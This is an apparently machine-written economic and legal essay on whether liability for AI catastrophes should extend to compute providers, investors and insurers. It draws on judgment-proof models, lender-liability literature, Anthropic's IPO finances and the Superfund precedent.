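# Extending Liability for AI Catastrophes to Compute Providers, Investors and Insurers

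## The gap between a catastrophe's cost and what a developer can pay

Extended liability makes a party pay for harm it did not itself cause, because it financed, supplied, owned or insured the party that did. US environmental law has used the idea since 1980, when the statute known as Superfund made several classes of firm liable for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, including some firms that never spilled anything. Applying it to artificial intelligence is a newer idea. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some of the harms people fear from these models would cost more than the company responsible could pay. If a model helped someone release a virus or bring down a power grid, the victims might win in court but never receive most of the money they were owed.

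One way to cover the shortfall is to extend liability to the firms around the developer, namely its chip makers, data centre owners, investors, lenders and insurers. Another is to keep liability with developers alone and have them share whatever one of them cannot pay. How much the choice matters depends first on the size of the shortfall.

### What the developer owes, and who else might

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. Its default standard is negligence, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers at an AI company who, while testing a new model, ask it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company would pay under negligence if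 its containment was careless, whereas strict liability would make it pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and rarely add new ones. A US developer today therefore faces mainly negligence claims, and possibly product liability claims if courts come to treat AI models as products.

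Winning such a case settles what the developer owes. Collecting is another matter. A defendant is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable, and the term covers some very rich defendants. A company with $50 billion is judgment-proof against a judgment of $80 billion, and $30 billion of the loss stays with the victims. (Such a company also has less reason to take care, since others would bear part of the cost of an accident.)

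If a second firm is also liable, the rule for dividing damages determines who bears the shortfall. Suppose a court holds the developer, which has $50 billion, responsible for $60 billion of the $80 billion in damages, and its cloud company responsible for the other $20 billion. If each owes only its own share, the cloud company pays $20 billion, the developer pays the $50 billion it has, and the victims go $10 billion short. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $80 billion from the cloud company. The cloud company can then seek contribution from the developer, but it can recover at most $50 billion, so it bears the $10 billion shortfall on top of its own share.

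Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. When a company fails owing billions, its creditors cannot collect the debt from its shareholders, however wealthy they are. Holding an AI developer's investors liable for more than they invested would require an exception to that rule.

### The firms around a developer

The supply chain for an AI product starts with chip makers. Nvidia, AMD and Google design processors, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them. Compute providers install the chips in data centres and rent out the capacity, which developers use to train models. A cloud host runs the trained model and serves it to customers. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, builds the model into its own work, and this is where the public usually encounters it. Investors, lenders and insurers supply money or cover to companies at several of these stages.

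Few of the large companies involved in AI have only one role. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, hosts Anthropic's Claude models, owns Anthropic shares and develops the rival Gemini models. Amazon is both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic committed in April to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, and under the same agreement Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, with up to $20 billion to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that SpaceX had merged with the AI developer xAI in February. SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, its competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The same piece describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which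 the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also sold $26.0 billion of stock privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). This class of stock has no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing in the US. Because of limited liability, the buyers together can lose no more than $26.0 billion on the shares. Extended liability would separately expose them as suppliers, for amounts unrelated to their investment.

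Contracts along the chain mostly shift losses downstream. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A third party injured by the model can still sue OpenAI because they never agreed to those terms. But a deployer that compensates the injured person first may recover very little from OpenAI.

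### Three sizes of loss

Leading developers can already pay for a loss of around $1 billion, with some help from insurance. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim by authors. Semafor reported that the company would pay part of this from its own funds, and Sellers (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover all of it.

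*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two benchmarks for larger losses: the $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina, and the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States by one estimate. The Katrina figure is in 2005 dollars and would be nearer $200 billion now. The pandemic figure comes from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, who in 2020 attributed about half of it to lost output and the rest to the value of lost life and health. No court would award the full $16 trillion, because US tort law mostly refuses compensation for economic loss to people who suffered no injury or property damage and, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, judges sometimes reduce liability they consider enormous or indeterminate.

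Anthropic is the best-documented developer to compare with these losses, because it had to disclose its finances to list its shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from the filing that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. In November, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest. Adding Anthropic's share of the proceeds and the $26.0 billion from suppliers to the June balance gives it roughly $250 billion in cash, before fees and whatever it has spent since June.

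Part of Friedman's argument is therefore out of date. In October 2025 he wrote that no single AI firm was likely to be able to cover losses on the scale of Katrina or the pandemic. At about that time, Anthropic had raised $32 billion in total, according to Semafor. On paper, it could now cover losses on Katrina's scale. OpenAI may not be far behind, with a funding round of $122 billion in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Smaller developers have far less money.

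The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, each reported between $94 billion and $102 billion of cash and securities in their accounts for September 2025, for a total of about $295 billion. Those accounts are a year older than Anthropic's, so the figures indicate only the order of magnitude. Each company also takes in more than $100 billion a year from its operations, so it could borrow against that income or pay a large judgment over several years.

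Insurance adds the least to what a developer can pay. CSIS cites a press report that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and finds that specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, have far more money. They held a record $790 billion of capital at the end of March 2026 (Evans, *Alternative / ILS capital rises to $141bn*, 2026), though the rating agency AM Best has given a lower figure of $705 billion (Intelligent Insurer, *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn*). But that capital already backs the world's hurricane, earthquake and accident policies, and victims of an AI disaster could reach only the part that insurers had committed to AI. Many insurers are now moving to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Anthropic warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the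 capacity to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

The table gives the share of each loss that each sum would cover if victims could take all of it.

| Loss | Anthropic's cash (about $250 billion) | Cash of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (about $295 billion) | Insurance on the scale of OpenAI's (about $0.3 billion) | All reinsurance capital (about $790 billion) |
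|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | all | all | 30% | all |
| $125 billion (Katrina) | all, on paper | all | 0.2% | all |
| $16 trillion (pandemic) | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.002% | 4.9% |

The cloud column is a high estimate of the money available, because a court would hold liable only the companies that had supplied the developer, and that might be one of the three or none.

### Why market value is the wrong number

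The table omits Anthropic's market value. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and a 17% rise on the first day of trading took it to about $1.75 trillion, or fourteen times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Victims could collect only a fraction of that market value.

A company's market value belongs to its shareholders and mostly reflects guesses about future profit. To raise money for victims from that value, the company would have to sell new shares after the catastrophe, to buyers who knew about the damages. Suppose the $1.75 trillion consists of $250 billion of cash and $1.5 trillion of expected profit. If customers left, governments restricted the models, and the expected profit lost nine-tenths of its value, the company would be worth $400 billion before it had paid anyone. If the damages exceeded that, nobody would buy new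 shares, because the buyers' money would go straight to the victims. The nine-tenths is invented, but a steep fall seems hard to avoid. Anthropic's share price has swung widely even without a catastrophe. *Fortune* reported that it dropped below the offer price within a week of listing and was about 45% above it by 4 December.

Victims would have to compete with other creditors for the cash. When a company cannot pay everyone, US bankruptcy law ranks the claims. Lenders with collateral are paid first, out of its value. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by a few favoured claims such as recent wages and certain taxes. Unsecured creditors then divide what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders come last, usually with nothing. Accident victims are ordinarily unsecured creditors, ranking level with suppliers whose contracts the company has broken.

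Anthropic has many such contracts. Parekh and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both put its commitments to buy compute at about $800 billion. Suppliers could not claim all of it, since they would have to deduct what they earned by renting the same capacity to someone else, and some contracts are easy to leave (either side can cancel SpaceX's on ninety days' notice). Suppose a quarter of the total, $200 billion, were valid claims. Victims of a Katrina-sized disaster would add $125 billion, bringing total claims to $325 billion against $250 billion of cash. Everyone would get 77 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $96 billion. If the full $800 billion counted, they would get $34 billion. The chips would not help them much, because any chips Anthropic leases belong to the lessor. Delay would also hurt the victims, because tort cases can take years or even decades and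 Anthropic raised this money to spend it.

Under ordinary rules, a compute provider that is owed money by a bankrupt developer takes part of what the victims would otherwise get. Extended liability would instead require the provider to help compensate them.

But the suppliers' own value would fall in the same event. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even one in which its own models did no harm. Suppliers share that exposure. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose a large customer and the value of its Anthropic shares just as lenders called on its $29 billion guarantee. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would suffer too, but they would still earn money from search advertising, online retail and office software, which makes them far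 more dependable payers than a data-centre company that earns all its revenue from AI.

### Harms that the developer, the chain or nobody can pay for

The lowest band covers harms that a developer can pay for on its own. For Anthropic, the band probably extends to some tens of billions of dollars, and the exact limit depends on how much of its cash has already gone to suppliers under contract when the judgment arrives. Within this band, extended liability brings victims no extra money. It can change which firm pays, but doing so means more litigation among the defendants.

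The middle band runs from the most the developer can pay up to a few hundred billion dollars. Extended liability adds substantial money here because the wider chain can pay for losses that the developer cannot. A Katrina-sized loss would fall near the bottom of the band if Anthropic caused it, and well inside the band if a developer with only $10 billion did. In the second case, victims suing the developer alone would recover at most 8 cents on the dollar. One large cloud company, if jointly and severally liable, could pay most or all of the rest over a few years.

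Nobody can pay for a catastrophe in the top band. The cash held by Anthropic and the three cloud companies, plus the entire capital of the world's reinsurers, comes to about $1.3 trillion, a twelfth of the pandemic figure. Even the full market value of the three cloud companies, roughly $10 trillion at the end of 2025, is less than the pandemic figure. Victims and governments would bear nearly all of such a loss under any liability rule, which is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues favour safety regulation in advance for the largest risks.

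The width of the middle band depends on the developer. At Google it hardly exists, because the developer and the cloud host belong to the same corporate group, although limited liability may still shield a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. For a start-up that rents chips for a few weeks and releases a powerful model for anyone to download, the band starts at a few million dollars and includes almost every harm worth suing over. Extended liability would therefore most help the victims of poorly funded developers, whose dealings with any one cloud company may be small and brief.

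## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care, and when charging others helps

Besides compensating victims, extended liability might make a catastrophe less likely. A developer that could never pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Charging a second firm can restore the missing incentive, leave the developer's behaviour unchanged, or make it slightly worse, depending mostly on how much of that behaviour the second firm can observe.

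### What the developer stands to lose

In Shavell's model a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. Care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. Every accident causes the same harm, h. The best choice for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But under strict liability, a firm whose assets, y, are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and if y is small enough it spends nothing.

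In a hypothetical example, a developer has $100 billion, and its model could cause $1 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $3 billion would cut the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%. This would lower expected harm by $10 billion, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so the precaution lowers its own expected loss by just $1 billion. The developer skips the precaution because it costs more than that.

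The same gap also distorts the decision whether to build the model. Without the precaution, the expected harm is 20, but the developer expects to pay only 2 of that. It would therefore build a model that earned it 5, even if nobody else benefited. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

For a company with shareholders, y should include everything they would lose in a catastrophe, which can be far more than a court could collect. Anthropic's shareholders stand to lose its whole market value, so its incentive problem is milder than if they could lose only its cash. The problem is severe for a start-up worth $50 million. Either company may still take too little care even if it could pay for all the harm it caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds other reasons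 for AI developers to do so, including a race for market share and overconfident founders.

### Adding a supplier with 400 at stake

Suppose the law now makes a supplier of computing power liable for up to 400 of the harm that the developer cannot pay. The supplier competes for business, so it charges the developer whatever it expects this liability to cost.

If the supplier can see whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges 8 without it (2% of 400) and 4 with it. The precaution then saves the developer 4 on the charge and 1 on its own expected loss. This total saving of 5 exceeds the precaution's cost of 3, so the developer takes it. The two firms would still skip a precaution costing 6, even though it would be worthwhile for society, because neither would pay for the last 500 of harm.

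A supplier that cannot see whether a developer takes the precaution has to charge everyone the same, so it expects no precaution and charges a flat 8. If the developer's owners put in the extra money, so that the developer still has 100 to lose, the precaution is still worth 1 to it and its care does not change. But the charge raises the developer's expected cost of building the model from 2 to 10, which will stop some projects that were never worth their risk. Compulsory insurance works in a similar way. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe care and to weaken the incentive to take care when they cannot.

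The timing of the charge matters too. A lender collects interest from a borrower that survives, and can collect little or nothing from one that a catastrophe has ruined. To receive 8 on average from a payment that arrives 98% of the time, it must ask for about 8.16. The developer then keeps 91.84 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. It has less to lose than before, and cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is now worth about 0.92 to it, down from 1. A precaution costing 0.95 would have paid for itself before the lender became liable and no longer does. (A flat charge of 8 has the same effect if it comes out of the developer's 100.)

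### Pitchford's result, and the replies to it

In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) showed that making lenders liable for a borrower's accidents can cause more accidents through this mechanism. The effect in the example is small because the catastrophe is unlikely. If the chance were 10%, the lender would need about 44, the developer would keep about 56 if it survived, and a one-point cut in the risk would be worth only 0.56 to the developer.

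Some lender liability is still desirable in Pitchford's model. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) explains that accidents in the model are rarest when total compensation equals the firm's current profit plus the owner's entire wealth. Below that level, the owner can cover an increase in compensation by putting more of her own money into the firm, which gives her more to lose. Once all her wealth is in the firm, any further compensation has to come from the lender, who recovers it through higher repayments in the years without an accident.

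The result depends on the assumptions that the lender cannot see how careful the firm is, breaks even, and faces one possible accident of fixed size, and that the owner's wealth is fixed in advance. Boyer and Laffont object to the last assumption because a liable lender would look for an owner rich enough to pay for the accident, and the problem would then disappear. Their objection is weaker for frontier AI, where the worst losses exceed anyone's wealth.

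Two replies in 2001 relaxed other assumptions. According to *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005), Balkenborg found that extended liability does more good when the lender has most of the bargaining power, and Lewis and Sappington found that it does more good when damage can vary in size. Bargaining power helps because a powerful lender already profits in the good years. Once liable, it may give some of that profit back to the firm as a reward for avoiding accidents, which a lender earning nothing extra cannot afford to do. Pitchford (2001), in a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepted that bargaining power and deep pockets weaken the perverse effect, but gave examples in which it persists because the firm has several choices to make. He also suggested that screening loans and monitoring borrowers may matter more than the contract's terms.

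### When a lender should pay only part

*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1994; journal version 1997) models how the right amount of liability depends on what the bank knows. In the model, a firm with no money of its own borrows a fixed sum in each of two periods, and its revenue in each period is high or low by chance. Taking care in the first period makes an accident less likely in the second. An accident would cause more damage than even the high revenue could cover.

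Holding the bank fully liable is best if it can see both the firm's profit and its care. The bank then insists on the right precautions and lends exactly when the project is worth its risks.

If the bank can see how much care the firm takes but not how much profit it makes, the firm can under-report its revenue and keep the difference. That money is a loss to the bank but not to society, because the firm still has it. A bank liable for all the damage therefore turns down some worthwhile projects, and Boyer and Laffont show that making it liable for only part of the damage can correct its first lending decision.

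The problem is harder when the bank cannot see how much care the firm takes. The bank cannot punish a ruined firm, so it has to reward the firm for each period without an accident, and it will do so only if it is liable for a large enough share of the damage. If that share is too large, however, the bank will not lend. When some share meets both conditions, the smallest such share gives the best result available. When none does, the state must choose between losing the project and allowing it with low care, unless it is willing to combine heavy liability with a subsidy for lending.

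The developer with 100 is a long way past that point. For a hidden precaution costing 3 to be worth taking, the developer must have 300 riding on a one-point change in the odds. Its supplier would have to promise a bonus of 200 if no catastrophe occurred, and it would almost always have to pay. In return it would save 4 of expected liability. The bonus would make sense only for a supplier liable for about 19,800, roughly twenty times the entire harm. A supplier that learns of carelessness only through the catastrophe itself therefore cannot buy care against rare events at any plausible level of liability. (Smaller accidents happen more often, so penalties tied to them need far less money, which is part of the appeal of punitive damages for near misses.)

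Boyer and Laffont treat the bank's knowledge as fixed, but note that liability might itself persuade banks to find out more. This may be the theory's most important gap when applied to AI. A compute provider that ignores its customers' safety practices today because it has no reason to ask might hire inspectors if it had $400 billion at stake, though how much they would discover is an empirical question.

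Jean Tirole argues in *From Pigou to Extended Liability* (2009) that charging a third party helps only if that party knows more about the risky firm than the government does. The government can tax risky firms directly and put the money into a fund, so it does not need a lender to collect on its behalf, and the partial liability that Pitchford recommends becomes unnecessary.

### Negligence can do better than strict liability

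Under strict liability the developer loses its 100 after any catastrophe, however careful it was, so taking care only halves its expected loss of 2. Under negligence a careful developer owes nothing, so taking care removes the whole expected loss. The developer would therefore take precautions that cost less than 1 under strict liability, and less than 2 under negligence if a court would require them, but neither rule would get it to spend 3.

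Others also have to contribute less money under negligence. The developer would take the precaution if it had more than 150 at stake under negligence, or more than 300 under strict liability. A supplier that could see the precaution would have to add just over 50 under negligence and just over 200 under strict liability.

All this assumes the developer can count on a court to recognise its care. If it thinks it has only an even chance of convincing a jury, the most it will spend falls from 2 to 1.5. Victims also do worse when a careful developer causes harm anyway, because they receive nothing. The ranking depends partly on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell assumes it takes effort and does not use up the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking for care that costs money, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway. With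 a 2% risk, this effect raises the strict-liability limit only from 1 to about 1.01, still well short of 2.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School applies the comparison to AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can therefore tell its executives that good safety practice offers some protection against ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

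He gives a fuller example in a footnote. A developer with $5 billion has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and there are three safety programmes it could adopt. The costs and risks below are his, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Safety programme | Cost ($ million) | Risk of catastrophe | Cost plus developer's expected loss under strict liability ($ million) | Cost plus society's expected loss ($ million) |
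|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme. Ramakrishnan holds that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes, depending on how closely courts' standard of reasonable care tracks reductions in risk. His figures support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one, which is best for society. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer could pay $50 million and escape liability instead of facing costs of $60 million. But if escaping liability required the $200 million comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence would make the comprehensive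 programme worthwhile only if more than $30 billion were at stake, so some other party would have to add at least $25 billion. Extended liability is therefore as much a complement to negligence as an alternative to it.

Scholars also dispute whether negligence can cover the decision to build a dangerous model. Shavell notes that under negligence a careful firm can ignore the remaining risk, so it may engage in the activity too much. The law professor Gabriel Weil uses this point to argue for strict liability in AI, where there may be no known precaution that would have worked. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also argues that developers capture only part of the benefit of their models, so strict liability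 would suppress some models worth having. A flat charge from suppliers could have the same effect. For example, society loses if the charge stops a project that would have earned the developer 5 and benefited everyone else by 30.

### Evidence from Texas oil wells

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower tested whether the prospect of bankruptcy changes what firms do. Oil and gas wells can contaminate groundwater, and somebody has to plug them when they run dry. Small producers in Texas could go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began to require a bond from every producer, which would pay the state if the producer did not. The bond was usually between $25,000 and $250,000, depending on how many wells the producer had. The rule applied to each producer from its next annual permit renewal, so Boomhower could compare producers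 that already had to post a bond with those that did not yet.

According to an earlier working-paper version, the requirement immediately pushed some producers out of the market, mostly small ones with worse environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Environmental outcomes improved sharply, including those related to groundwater. Shavell's model predicts this pattern, since large producers could already pay for their wells and the bond did not add to what they stood to lose.

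The study is good evidence that inability to pay affects conduct, but weaker evidence about extended liability for AI. A company that sells bonds risks a modest, known sum. It can count a producer's wells and estimate the cost of plugging them from thousands of earlier cases, whereas nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

Firms can also respond to liability by changing their structure. Boyer and Laffont cite a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found a significant increase in small corporations in hazardous industries after US liability law changed in the 1970s. Tirole interprets this as firms moving risky work into companies with too little money to be worth suing. Boomhower's results make it likely that these small companies were less careful, though the increase in their number cannot show this on its own.

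### Four conditions for charging a third party

Charging a third party improves care only if that party has money to lose. Hiriart and Martimort calculate the minimum wealth it needs for its liability to fully make up for a regulator's lack of control over contracts. The third party must also still have the money after the catastrophe. Tirole models a group of firms that monitor and guarantee one another, and finds that charging the survivors makes sense if they tend to be healthy when the others fail. If they tend to be in trouble at the same time, the best policy is to support them. An AI catastrophe could easily leave a data-centre company with no other business in trouble at the same time as the firm that caused it.

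The supplier must also be able to observe the risk before the harm occurs. In the example, the saving is 5 if it can and 1 or less if it cannot. Developers may resist because, as Ramakrishnan warns, the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking for dangers in their own models and disclosing what they find. If nobody tests a model, the supplier has no results on which to base its price.

Knowing about a risk is of little use without influence over the developer's conduct. Shavell expects extended liability to reduce risk only to the degree that the other party can control what the injurer does. Forms of control include a higher price and a contract that lets a supplier cut off service. Both are weak if the developer can buy the same thing from a firm that does not scrutinize its customers.

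Finally, the third party must not be able to withdraw or restructure easily. In Boyer and Laffont's model, the bank stops lending when its liability grows too large, even to projects worth funding. In Boyd and Ingberman's 1994 model, which Boyer and Laffont describe, retailers became liable for what manufacturers could not pay. Wealthy retailers then preferred to buy from wealthy manufacturers, while poor retailers bought from poor manufacturers, whose prices stayed low because neither could pay for an accident. If the same happened with AI, extended liability would reach the firms that needed it least, and the riskiest developers would buy computing power from companies that could not pay for an accident either.

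## How Superfund divides a clean-up bill and what the dividing costs

Superfund has been in force long enough for there to be records of who paid for clean-ups and how much money went to disputes over the bill. The law's full name is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, and its nickname comes from the trust fund it created.

### Love Canal and the law of 1980

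In 1978 chemicals were leaking from an old dump at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Developers had built homes on the dump, and residents began to develop cancer and other illnesses, according to *Superfund* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. President Carter declared the neighbourhood a disaster area. *Direct Liability for Hazardous Substance Cleanups under CERCLA* (Healy, 1992) lists two other scandals of the period: 17,000 rusting drums of chemicals near Louisville, Kentucky, and a company's secret discharges of the insecticide kepone into the James River in Virginia. Congress concluded that existing law did not allow a fast, large response, particularly at abandoned sites.

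Superfund gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) money and legal powers to deal with contamination that already exists, but does not regulate how firms handle waste. The agency puts the worst sites on its National Priorities List, which had 1,343 entries in September 2025.

### Who is liable, and for what

The statute makes four classes of party liable for cleaning up a site: its present owners and operators, those who owned or operated it when the waste arrived, those who arranged for the disposal (usually the factories that produced the waste), and transporters who chose the site. The first class extends liability furthest, because a present owner may have bought the land decades after the dumping stopped, whereas a factory that sent drums to a leaking dump helped cause the problem. Lenders that hold a site as collateral are exempt if they stay out of its management. The rules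 for parent companies and later purchasers are more complicated.

Liability is strict, so a firm that followed every standard of its day still has to pay. The EPA needs to show only that waste of the same type as the defendant's was at a site with a leak or the threat of one, not that the defendant's own waste escaped. Liability is also retroactive and covers dumping from before 1980. The few defences include acts of war, acts of God and the conduct of an unrelated third party.

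Congress left open how several liable parties should divide a clean-up bill. A federal court in southern Ohio considered the question in *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp* (1983). The government had sued 24 companies over a waste plant in Hamilton, Ohio, which held about 608,000 pounds of waste from 289 generators and transporters, according to LexPlug's summary of the case. The defendants asked for an early ruling that they were not jointly and severally liable, pointing out that Congress had deleted those words from the legislation shortly before passing it.

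Judge Carl Rubin refused. The bill's sponsors had explained that they cut the phrase so that courts could apply ordinary common-law principles case by case. Rubin gave little weight to a contrary speech by Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed the bill. Under those principles, each defendant pays only for its own part of the harm if there is a reasonable basis for dividing it. If the harm is indivisible, each defendant is liable for all of it. Rubin also required the defendants to prove that the harm could be divided. This was a heavy burden because chemicals mix in the ground and many dumps kept poor records.

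### Orders, suits and settlements

The EPA can clean up a site with money from the fund and sue the responsible parties for the cost, or it can order them to do the work themselves. A party that ignores an order without good reason risks daily fines and damages of up to three times what the fund then has to spend.

In a contribution suit, the court divides the cost among the liable parties in whatever way it finds fair. A party that settles with the government is protected from such suits over the matters the settlement covers. This pressures the other parties to settle too, since those who hold out may have to pay any costs that remain after the settlements.

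By 2007 the EPA had completed 4,642 enforcement actions at listed sites. GAO found that 79% ended in agreement and 1% in a court judgment, although some of the agreements came after years of litigation. The EPA identified 528 parties at one abandoned recycling plant. *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (1992), a study for ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, mentions dry cleaners, hospitals and pizza parlours among the defendants at typical sites. The EPA offers small contributors like these early settlements, which let them pay a fixed sum and leave.

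### How the railways got their share down to 9%

The Supreme Court made it easier to divide a clean-up bill in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals in Arvin, California, had spilled pesticides on its land for 28 years and was insolvent by 1989. State and federal agencies had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998, and they pursued two railway companies, which had leased the distributor a small adjoining plot, and Shell, which had sold it two of the pesticides. An appeals court held all three companies jointly and severally liable for the governments' costs.

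The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with one dissent, and approved the trial judge's decision to charge the railways 9%. Nobody could measure how much had spilled on each plot, so the judge used rough arithmetic instead. The railways' plot made up 19% of the site, the distributor had used it for about 45% of its time in business, and the two chemicals that needed cleaning up there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying the three gives roughly 6%, which the judge raised by half to allow for error.

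The Court held that Shell was not liable at all. A company arranges for disposal only if it intends to dispose of something, and selling a useful product while knowing that customers spill some of it is not enough. Shell had issued safety manuals, given discounts to distributors that improved their equipment, and later required inspections. The appeal court had counted Shell's advice and supervision as grounds for holding it liable. If the Court had agreed, suppliers would have had a reason to stop monitoring their customers, and extended liability depends on that monitoring.

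Because the distributor was insolvent and Shell was not liable, the governments had nobody left to charge for the other 91%. The railways first sued over the site in 1992, so it took seventeen years to decide who owed what on a bill of about $8 million.

### Ten contributors, four of them insolvent

Suppose a site costs $100 million to clean up, ten firms each sent a tenth of the waste, and four of the ten are insolvent. The $40 million that those four cannot pay is called the orphan share.

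Under joint and several liability, the EPA can demand the whole $100 million from any one of the six solvent firms. That firm then sues the other five for contribution. If the court spreads the orphan share equally, each of the six pays $16.7 million, with $10 million covering its own waste and $6.7 million covering the insolvent firms' waste. The firm the EPA chose also bears the cost of the contribution suits and the risk that another firm will fail before paying its share. If one failed, the remaining five would owe $20 million each.

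Under proportionate shares, each solvent firm pays only $10 million, and the fund pays the remaining $40 million. The result can also lie between the two. A single firm might persuade a court, as the railways did, that its own part of the harm is separable. It would then pay $10 million, and the other five would divide $90 million. Or the EPA might forgive part of the bill, an assumed $8 million in the table, to get a settlement.

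| Rule | Each solvent firm pays ($ million) | The fund pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 16.7 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with $8 million forgiven | 15.3 | 8 |
| Joint and several, but one firm proves its share separable | 10 for that firm, 18 for each of the others | 0 |
| Proportionate shares | 10 | 40 |

The EPA began offering compensation for orphan shares in the 1990s because solvent firms resisted paying for bankrupt ones. Some lawyers told GAO that the sums were often too small to persuade anybody to settle. One added that the offers could delay settlement, since the agency compensates only for money it has already spent and a firm that waits may get a better offer.

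A firm's bill under joint and several liability therefore depends partly on whether the site's other users can pay. This gives the firm a reason to avoid sites whose other users look likely to become insolvent, but once it has disposed of its waste, it can only fight over how the bill is divided. An AI case could be more lopsided than this example, because the insolvent party might be a developer responsible for most of the harm. A supplier with a 10% share could then owe the entire bill, ten times its share.

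### The taxes behind the fund

The trust fund exists to pay for cleaning up sites whose responsible parties cannot pay or cannot be found (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals, and later also on corporate income, supplied 68% of the fund's revenue from 1981 to 1995, about $18 billion in 2007 dollars. The authority to collect these taxes expired in 1995. Over the next twelve years they brought in only 6% of revenue, from adjustments to old tax returns, while general government money supplied 59%.

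The infrastructure act of 2021 restored Superfund's tax on chemicals from July 2022, at twice the old rates. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 restored the tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products from January 2023. Neither act restored the corporate income tax that had also funded Superfund.

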